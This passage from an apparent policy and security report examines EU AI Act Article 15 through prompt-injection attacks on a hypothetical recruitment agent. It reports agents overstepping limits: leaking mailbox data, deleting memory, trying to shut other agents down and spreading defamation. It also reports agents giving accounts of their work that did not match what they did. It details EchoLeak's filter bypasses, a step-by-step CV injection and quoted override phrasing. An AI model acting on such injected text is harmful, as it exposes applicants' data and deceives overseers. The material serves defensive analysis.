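The Act's wording for adversarial examples fits best, because the attacker designs the calendar title to make the model go wrong. The developer trained the model to follow instructions, but also to distinguish a tool's result from a user's request. By that measure, the model makes a mistake when it obeys the result as if it were a request.

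CEN-CENELEC's definition is narrower because it requires a "small perturbation", and its example is an artificial noise pattern that misleads an image recognition system. A plain English sentence in a calendar title is not a perturbation of that sort, although a single line in a ten-page CV might count as one. The draft's definition of model evasion does not require the perturbation to be small.

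The draft's concept of data poisoning is broader than the Act's. The Act refers to training data, which ordinarily does not include API responses. The draft adds data used during inference (while the model is running), and elsewhere it counts user inputs, system prompts and contextual information as inference data. Read literally, this would make almost any hostile input a case of data poisoning. The extension makes more sense for stored data that the agent searches repeatedly, such as a false entry in the applicant database that affects every later search.

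"Model flaws", the last item in the Act's list, might also cover the hidden instruction. Nolte and colleagues find the term vague and without an established counterpart in machine learning research. They suggest reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. That reading would include a model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data, which a reading limited to coding errors would exclude because the inability doesn't come from a bug.

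The consequences of the attack are also hard to classify. Nolte and colleagues describe confidentiality attacks as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself, and the draft's examples are similar. If the agent emails applicants' files to an outsider, most people would call that a breach of confidentiality, but files the agent has just fetched through an API are neither training data nor part of the model. This leak fits better under the general duty to prevent outsiders from altering the system's use.

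The duty applies however a provider classifies an attack, because the first sentence of paragraph 5 is general and the list of attacks is open. The classification matters more for choosing defences and tests, since the draft standard has separate clauses for poisoning, adversarial attacks and threats to generative AI. A provider that classifies prompt injection as poisoning might inspect its databases carefully but never test the effect of a hostile live API response.

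### Errors, attackers and authorised users

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 of Article 15, on robustness, as concerning unintentional causes and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as concerning intentional ones. If the calendar service returns times in the wrong time zone because of a software update, the agent's reaction is a question of robustness, but if someone changes the times to make a candidate miss an interview, it is a question of cybersecurity. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that a robustness problem doesn't require an attacker. It refers to errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, and gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies.

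Article 15 uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" differently from related fields. Machine learning researchers call resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs "adversarial robustness", but the AI Act treats it mainly as cybersecurity. The EU Cybersecurity Act also counts unintentional threats as cybersecurity. A vendor that receives a "robustness report" from its model supplier should therefore check which paragraph of Article 15 the tests address.

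For agents, the same weakness can fall under either paragraph. A manager might write "Tell everyone the interviews are off" in a calendar entry as a note to a human assistant. If the agent reads the entry while looking for free times and emails the candidates, it has made the same mistake as in a prompt injection, but nobody attacked it. The agent usually can't determine what the writer intended. A vendor that tests only malicious instructions would miss the innocent ones, which fall under paragraph 4, arguably the stricter standard.

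Paragraph 4 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Its rule on them applies to systems that continue to learn after release, which an agent with a fixed model does not do in the usual sense. But such an agent still creates a feedback loop if it writes summaries of applicants to a database and reads them back weeks later, and an early error can then affect every later ranking. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty in paragraph 1 may also require providers to address loops in systems that do not learn.

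The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in paragraph 5 clearly covers an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, because the employer invited the applicant to submit a CV, not to direct the agent. It also covers a thief who logs in with a recruiter's password, even though every credential check succeeds.

It is less clear whether Article 15 covers misuse by a recruiter, such as one who is about to join a competitor and asks the agent to send every applicant's file to a private address. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", but the employer has authorised the recruiter to use the agent, and an employee of the deployer is not obviously a third party. Recital 76 replaces "unauthorised" with "malicious" but keeps "third parties". Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, in which people get a model to bypass its safety constraints, closer to cybersecurity because the aim is to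 prevent misuse. CEN-CENELEC's definition of direct prompt injection requires an attacker, but not an outsider. Neither source explains how misuse by an authorised employee would fit the article's wording.

On the current wording, paragraph 5 probably does not protect against a recruiter who stays within the permissions that the employer granted, and it is unclear whether it covers one who tricks the agent into exceeding them. Authorisation is arguably specific to an action, so a recruiter with permission to schedule interviews would be "unauthorised" when exporting files, but that does not establish that the recruiter is a "third party". Paragraph 4 mentions interaction with people, but it covers errors and faults, not deliberate misuse.

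The provider still has to address the recruiter's misuse, because Article 9 requires it to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If an agent can read applicants' files and send email, the provider can easily foresee an employee using it to export data.

### How much resilience is enough

Article 15 sets no threshold for compliance. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act underspecifies both what robustness means and how to assess it, which leaves providers with little direction on how to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, though it plans others on the requirements themselves. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools.

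Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two standards by treating paragraph 1 as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes specific, so that an appropriate level of robustness means as much resilience as possible.

Even under this stricter standard, a system need not be perfect. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows a residual risk if it is acceptable. *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also ties the appropriate level of protection to the intended purpose. A recruitment agent that sends emails by itself therefore needs stronger protection than one that only drafts them for a recruiter. Because the state of the art changes, Nolte and colleagues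 conclude that providers must regularly reassess the level of protection.

For cybersecurity, paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient", without the qualifier "as possible", and requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. These are again risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so leaking applicants' health information matters much more than leaking the employer's salary strategy.

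Nolte and colleagues infer that the Act sets a slightly higher standard for robustness than for cybersecurity. They suggest this is because providers can mostly control errors and faults, but not attackers. Their reading of the text is plausible, but the reason fits agents poorly. The vendor of the recruitment agent can't prevent an outage at the calendar company, but it can decide whether a manipulated model is able to send files to an unknown address. Since the vendor controls much of what limits the damage from an attack, the weaker wording of paragraph 5 is not a good excuse for leaving that permission open.

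Another difference is that paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures for cybersecurity, while CEN-CENELEC includes both kinds in the scope of its draft. Securing API connections would be difficult without organisational measures, because somebody at the vendor has to approve new MCP servers, review changed tool descriptions and revoke a leaked token, even at the weekend.

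## How do attackers misuse an agent's access to APIs?

Attackers usually don't need an agent's credentials to misuse its API access. They can supply text or data that leads the model to write a tool call that serves them. Ordinary code then sends the call with the owner's valid token, and the service receives what looks like a normal request. Attackers can also use stolen tokens or malicious tool packages, but these target the connection more than the model's choices.

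*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 128 papers and groups attacks by the access an attacker has while the attack runs. An external attacker can only change what the agent may later read or use, such as a web page or a tool's description. A user-level attacker writes all or part of the agent's input. An internal attacker can reach parts of the agent itself, such as its memory or its model. Kim and colleagues consider internal attackers the most dangerous and external attackers more realistic. Most of the routes below need only external access.

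OWASP (2025), a security community best known for its list of web application risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with input from more than 100 experts. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the ten categories with their codes. The categories include both causes, such as supply chain vulnerabilities, and consequences, such as cascading failures, so a single attack often fits several. The table matches each attack route to its nearest entry in both lists.

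| Route | Where the attacker gets in | Vector in Kim and colleagues | Closest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool results | Document, message or API response | Indirect prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Tool server | Tool poisoning and manipulation | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| Altered arguments | Any content from which the model takes a value | Malicious data injection or indirect prompt injection | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
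| Reading through one tool, sending through another | Document, message or API response | Indirect prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| Harmful actions within granted scopes | Message to the agent | Direct prompt injection | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02); Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) |
| Poisoned memory | Anything the agent stores and rereads | Memory poisoning | Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
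| Instructions passed between agents | Another agent's output | No separate vector | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) |

Researchers have written about some routes far more than others. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) lists 284 distinct attacks drawn from 98 sources. The largest group, with 70 attacks, manipulates tools and their interfaces. Prompt injection follows with 57, and reusable skills and supply chains with 51. These counts reflect the published literature and don't measure how often attackers use each route. They also depend on judgment. The two people who coded the sources initially recorded 367 different attacks between them, and only 164 appeared on both lists.

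### Instructions in tool results and descriptions

In the best-known method, the attacker writes an instruction somewhere the agent will look, and the agent fetches it with a read-only tool during an ordinary task. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of a conversation on Slack, a workplace chat service. One message contains an instruction to find a confidential file on a cloud drive and forward it to an outsider. If the model complies, the attacker has used the agent's permissions to access the drive and send files without having either permission. An instruction in a CV can likewise cause a recruitment agent to call any of its tools.

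Agents can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because some tasks depend on following them. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code with an instruction to enter it on a confirmation page, and the agent has to follow that instruction to finish the task. Unlike an attack, this step serves the user's request, but a filter can't determine that from the text of the email alone.

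A poisoned tool description takes effect before the model makes any call. The attacker must control a tool server or the text it publishes. The description can contain an instruction about a different tool, as in the calendar supplier example, where the description of `find_free_slots` included an instruction to email candidates' files. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to run any code. They also describe tools that behave well during inspection and change after deployment, so a vendor that reviews a server only once, before connecting it, can miss the attack.

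A tool's description also influences whether the model chooses it. If the recruitment agent had two calendar tools, an attacker who controlled one could word its description so that the model nearly always chose it. The attacker would then receive the interviewers' names and decide which times the agent offered to candidates. Li and colleagues cite ToolHijacker, a method that optimises descriptions to make models choose the attacker's tool. Permission checks would not stop this attack, because the employer had approved both tools.

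Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. They placed the same hostile text either in a tool's result or in its description. Against Gemini 3 Flash, 75% of attacks succeeded through the description and 9% through the result, while against GPT-4.1, 7% succeeded through the description and 55% through the result. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed. So a vendor that compares models only on hostile tool results could choose the one most exposed to poisoned descriptions.

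### Correct tools with altered arguments

An attacker can also change one value in the agent's plan and leave the steps the same. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to pay a bill to the recipient named in a particular file, but a message from another source gets the agent to use a different account. The agent still reads the file and makes one payment of the right amount, so a check of only which tools it calls won't detect the change.

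*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called parameter poisoning, which succeeds if the agent executes a call containing the attacker's value. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can edit content such as email bodies, reviews and transaction notes, but not the user's request, the tools or protected records. Wang and colleagues built 144 test cases on AgentDojo and ran each with and without the attacker's content. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases against an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B and in 58% against one running on GPT-4o.

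Both models are well behind the best current ones, so newer agents may do better. But the problem is difficult for any model, because the user wants the agent to take values from what it has read.

Wang and colleagues define the problem in terms of authority. For a task T, a source r and a fact f that helps to determine an argument:

A_T(r, f) = 1 if r has authority to support f in task T, and 0 otherwise

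Parameter poisoning occurs when a source influences an argument over which it has no authority, meaning its value is 0. Suppose the recruiter asks the agent to schedule Ms Okafor's interview with Mr Keller. Mr Keller's calendar has the value 1 for when he is free, but 0 for Ms Okafor's email address, which should come from her application. Someone could send Mr Keller a calendar invitation with a note that Ms Okafor has changed her email address. If the agent uses the new address, it sends her interview details to a stranger.

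The note contains a false statement but no instruction, so a filter that searches for commands would probably miss it. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate vector, malicious data injection. The note still fits Article 15's wording for adversarial examples.

Some attackers exploit wrong values that the model itself generates. Kim and colleagues describe an attack on coding agents in which the attacker registers a malicious software package under a name that models often invent, then waits for an agent to install it.

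### Reading through one tool and sending through another

An agent can leak data even if no single tool can both read and send it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to get data out. The recruitment agent has all three through `search_applicants`, `read_cv` and `send_email`. Kim and colleagues note that data in an agent can flow from any untrusted input to any output, including later tool calls.

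The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gave the first-hand account for Aim Labs, the research team that found it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack in four steps, three of which got past a safeguard:

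1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email phrased its instructions as an ordinary business request to the human reader, which got it past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, it put confidential data into the address of a link in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
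3. The attacker had Copilot present the link as an image. The employee's application loaded images automatically, so the data could leave without a click.
4. The application blocked images from unapproved domains. The attacker therefore routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the attacker's address on the application's behalf.

The attack could reach anything Copilot retrieved, which could include the employee's emails and any file the employee could open. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May without customers having to do anything, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since begun removing embedded images and the less common kind of link from content that arrives from outside. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages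 out of Copilot's context in some situations.

Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but the employee's own application sent the data out in an image request. So removing `send_email` from the recruitment agent may not be enough for a vendor to prevent data leaks. An attacker could try the same method if the recruiter's screen loads images from the agent's replies.

Prompt injection also reached private repositories on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, in a 2025 demonstration against GitHub's MCP server that Kim and colleagues mention. Anyone can post an issue in a public repository, so an agent that uses one token for both public and private repositories reads strangers' text while it has access to confidential code. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from accessing the private code.

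Researchers discovered EchoLeak and showed that it could be used to steal data from a live product, but Microsoft saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, which is true only in the sense that researchers proved the theft was possible. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so it was new mainly because it needed no click.

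Confirmed attacks on real victims are harder to find than the literature suggests. Kim and colleagues include EchoLeak among attacks that "have compromised sensitive information", although it has no known victims. They also say that attackers are exploiting web agents to get into people's bank accounts, but describe no victims. Cycode's vendor article *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* counts the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, among the incidents behind OWASP's list. Amazon Q has more than 950,000 installs, but that figure measures how many people the attack might have reached rather than how many it harmed.

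The small number of known victims is only weak evidence that attackers aren't trying. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. A valid API call that misuses an agent's access may also leave nothing unusual in the receiving service's logs.

### A two-week test of deployed agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos* (not Truong-Le and colleagues' review of the same title), tested running agents instead of using a benchmark. The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command, and could use email and Discord and edit its own instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026,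 twenty AI researchers attacked the agents, mostly by writing to them as people other than their owners.

Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches in a study designed to test whether serious failures could happen, not how often they do. The agents had far wider permissions than a careful vendor would grant, so the study shows that these attacks work against capable models, but not how well they would work against a well-restricted agent.

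Several attacks used only permissions that the owner had granted. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out on an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the team had planted fictional personal data. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything, including that number and a bank account number.

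TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes tool misuse as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. All three causes could apply to Jarvis, but there were no grounds for the mail service to reject Jarvis's calls, since Jarvis's job was to read the mailbox. The error was in who received the answer, which no permission scope covered.

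Attackers can also use an agent's permissions to exhaust a system's resources. One researcher asked two agents to remember every conversation, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the owner's email server stopped working. Neither agent warned the owner about the growing storage use.

Impersonation worked when the agent, Ash, lost track of an earlier conversation. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and settings files, and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest that putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord. Having ordinary code check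 the ID would be safer still, because an attacker couldn't then persuade the model to skip the check.

#### Poisoned memory

An attacker can also plant text that the agent stores and acts on much later. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this as planting false knowledge or triggering harmful behaviour "across sessions or agents". In Truong-Le and colleagues' review, 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieved data took effect only when the agent retrieved the planted content, so a test that ends after one conversation would miss them.

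In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server.

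Kim and colleagues classify memory poisoning as an attack by someone with internal access, but this researcher only had to talk to the agent. An applicant might be able to do the same if the recruitment agent summarises CVs and rereads its summaries weeks later. A false claim in a CV that HR has already approved the candidate would then appear in the agent's own notes, with nothing to show that it came from the candidate. The agent might trust the note more than it trusted the original CV. Storing the source with each note would at least let later checks identify which claims came from candidates.

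#### Instructions passed between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Ash shared the link to the manipulated constitution with other agents and explained its purpose without being asked. In a later test, a researcher impersonating Ash's owner invented an emergency and told Ash to spread a defamatory message about a fictional person. Ash sent the message to its full mailing list within minutes.

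An attacker who hides an instruction in a message between agents can use the receiving agent's permissions, even if the sending agent lacks them. Suppose the vendor splits the recruitment agent into one that reads CVs and one that sends emails. The first can't send emails, but if its summary of a CV includes a hidden instruction to send one, the second can carry it out. Splitting the agent therefore helps only if the vendor restricts what passes between the two, for example to scores and dates. Truong-Le and colleagues add that messages that each look harmless can combine into an attack, so checking them one at a time may not be enough.

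Agents can also help defend each other by communicating. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move files. Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like social engineering, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

Other attacks in the study failed too. One agent decoded a disguised message that asked it to spread malicious instructions, and refused. It also rejected fake configuration commands and instructions hidden in an image. Jarvis refused to bypass the mail API and edit stored emails directly, even after the researcher pointed out that it technically could.

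Some of these successes were fragile. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate, but they confirmed their suspicion by messaging the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer.

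### From a CV to other applicants' data

An attack on the recruitment agent could combine several of these routes without anyone stealing a credential, and with every API working as its developers intended. Suppose an attacker applies for a vacancy under a false name, with a working email address. The recruiter then asks the agent, "Invite the five strongest applicants to interview."

1. The attacker uploads a CV that contains a sentence in white text on a white background. It poses as a note on how to process the application and asks the agent to send the other candidates' details to the attacker's address. *Check:* software could compare the text in the file with what a person can see on the page and reject files that differ. This would not catch an instruction in visible text.

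2. `read_cv` returns the text of the CVs, and the application adds all of it to the model's context, including the hidden sentence. *Check:* a filter could scan each CV for instructions first. Alternatively, a separate model without tools could extract qualifications and dates into fixed fields, so that the agent never receives the full text.

3. The model calls `search_applicants` for everyone who applied for the vacancy. It needs this call to rank the applicants anyway, so the request looks normal. *Check:* the database could return only the fields needed for ranking, without phone numbers, home addresses or health information. The attack could continue, but the agent would have less to disclose.

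4. If the hidden sentence also asks for applicants to other vacancies, the database returns them too, because the agent's account covers all open vacancies. *Check:* the application could restrict each search to the vacancy that the recruiter has open.

5. The model writes five invitations and a sixth email, which sends the other applicants' details to the attacker. *Check:* code could refuse to send to anyone outside the applicant database, but the attacker is in that database. A stricter rule would allow emails only to the five people on the shortlist. Even that would fail if the attacker's invented career was impressive enough to get onto it. The most reliable check here is to build each email from a template that can use only the recipient's own record.

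6. The application may ask the recruiter to approve the emails. *Check:* the recruiter could notice the sixth one, provided that the screen shows every recipient and the full text. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests in practice, and a recruiter who has just read five nearly identical invitations may not read the next message closely.

7. The mail provider accepts the token and delivers the emails. *Check:* a filter on outgoing mail could hold any message that contains several people's contact details. This is the last chance to prevent the disclosure.

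8. The agent reports that it has invited five applicants. *Check:* the employer could compare this report with the mail log, which contains six messages. Shapira and colleagues repeatedly found agents reporting results that didn't match what they had done, so an employer shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. The comparison can't bring the data back, but it could stop the attacker from doing the same with the next vacancy.

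## How often do attacks succeed, and do training and filters stop them?

A single hidden instruction now usually fails against the best models, but an attacker who can keep rewording and retrying it still succeeds fairly often. Most published defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack have failed once researchers designed attacks against them. Attack success rates in tests reported in 2026 range from 0% to 99%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what each test counted.

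### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) counts a success only if the agent has carried out the attacker's action. Ordinary code checks this afterwards by inspecting the simulated environment, for example to see whether an email was sent. The check matters because an agent can announce an action and then fail to complete it. When Hofer and colleagues used a model as a judge to guide their attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only 52% of the successes the judge predicted were real.

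Researchers also measure how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack. An agent that stopped work at every suspicious sentence would resist attacks but be useless. In the earlier example of a malicious CV, the recruitment agent completed both the recruiter's task and the attacker's. A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak model. Hofer and colleagues suspect that Gemma3-4B resisted their attacks partly because it was bad at following complex tool instructions.

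A fixed attack uses text written before the test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that automates adaptive attacks. A model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, reasons about why they failed and which kind of defence is probably active, and writes a new injection. The benchmark tests the injection on the defended agent and adds the result to the list. It runs six of these rounds for each target. The attacking model's only feedback is a count of successes, and a dishonest applicant could learn nearly as much by waiting to see whether an email arrives.

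The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that halves the chance per attempt to 0.5% only lowers this to 39%. An attacker could get a hundred attempts by applying under false names, or by sending one CV to a hundred employers that use the same agent.

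Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation, and the actual success rate can be higher or lower than it predicts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79% after eight. This is probably because attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and almost never in others, where further attempts add little.

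In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking model succeeded more often when it could study each failure before trying again than when it made the same number of unrelated attempts. This advantage grew with the number of tries.

An average success rate also doesn't show how many different tasks an attacker can break. Hofer and colleagues ran two kinds of attack on GPT-5, one tailored to each task and one written to work across many tasks. Each succeeded in just under 5% of runs, but over repeated attempts the tailored attack succeeded at least once on about 14% of the task pairs and the general one on 30%.

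### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Two benchmarks from 2024 made these attacks measurable. AgentDojo, which many later studies reuse, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026). InjecAgent tested 30 agents on attacks that harm users directly or steal their data. In its best-known result, as reported by Hashmi and colleagues, attacks against a GPT-4 agent succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when the attacker added a stock hacking prompt.

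These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Both benchmarks came with fixed attack texts, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such texts had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. This also makes the old tests misleading for judging defences. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. Even a useless defence on that model would therefore appear to stop nearly every attack.

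### People, search programs and swarms

Human attackers found weaknesses in all 13 models tested in a competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Overall, 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents that called tools through text, as the recruitment agent does, compared with 2.5% against coding agents.

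Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on the models' single-turn vulnerability, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the competition usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to Article 15, because applicants whose files have leaked gain little if the agent mentions the leak afterwards.

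The competition also showed that an attacker may not need access to the agent they are targeting. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. One template, in which the model is told that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks developed on weak models transferred badly. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and Hofer and colleagues found that texts optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small free model, succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

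Attacks succeed much more often when a stronger model writes them. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the general attack on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote the injections, but 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were also subtler than those that worked on weak models. Announcing a "system override" usually worked on Qwen3-4B, whereas GPT-5 tended to ignore such commands and was more vulnerable to text that fitted the task it was already doing.

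Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a swarm of 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best injections so far, and could test up to 320 injections per scenario between them. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, the swarm broke 99% of 100 scenarios against each of three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Against Gemini 4 Argon itself, it broke 13% within 150 tests and 34% within 320. If the chance of success per test had stayed constant, it would have broken only about 26% within 320 tests, so the attackers seem to have improved as they went along. Weaker Gemini models attacking Argon broke at most 1% of scenarios within 150 tests.

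Two features limit what a vendor can conclude from this test. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, and the attacker's goal was a random, harmless tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent booked a tutor. They chose harmless goals to test whether a model obeys text in a tool result, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might well be more careful about a request to export a database. But emailing an applicant also looks harmless, and it is the call that someone attacking the recruitment agent most needs.

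In a smaller test that left Google's outside defences on, a version of the swarm used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 tests per scenario. An earlier publicly available attack succeeded in 2.

### What the system cards report

Developers' own results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

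The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. They are not a random sample, since attackers choose whatever the tests left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes about its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

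TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports attack success rates from an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages or tool results succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions, Terra and Luna. The recruitment agent receives CVs through a tool, so the rates for hidden attacks are the ones that matter to its vendor.

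It is tempting to put such numbers in a ranking, but they measure different things:

| Result | What it counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 (Dziemian and colleagues) | Successful attempts | Human attackers; the reply usually had to hide the attack |
| 2.0%, Claude Opus 5 (The Decoder) | Success after 15 attempts | Gray Swan's benchmark |
| 3.77%, GPT-5.6 Sol (TechRepublic) | Successful attempts, averaged | OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions |
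| 4.7%, GPT-5 (Hofer and colleagues) | Successful runs | Automated search; 80 task pairs |
| 34%, Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | Scenarios broken within 320 tests | Harmless goals; outside defences off |
| 57.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | Success by the 200th attempt | Graphical interface; safeguards on |

The table's results can be compared only within one test, such as Opus 5 against Opus 4.8. The table therefore does not show that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-5.6, or that Gemini 4 Argon is worse than either. Even within one test, a result holds only for the attack route used, as Sakib and colleagues' comparison of tool results and tool descriptions showed.

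A model can also score differently on old and new attacks. Wallace and colleagues reran the successful human attacks from the Gray Swan competition on GPT-5.6, and none worked. When their automated attacker wrote new injections for the same scenarios, just under 4% of attempts succeeded. The second result is closer to what a vendor needs to know, because the first shows only that GPT-5.6 resists last year's attacks.

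### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to solve the problem by training models to give instructions more or less weight depending on their source. Wallace and colleagues describe a ranking that puts the system message first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's request and finally tool results. A sentence in a CV arrives in a tool result, so a model that follows the ranking would not let it override the recruiter's request.

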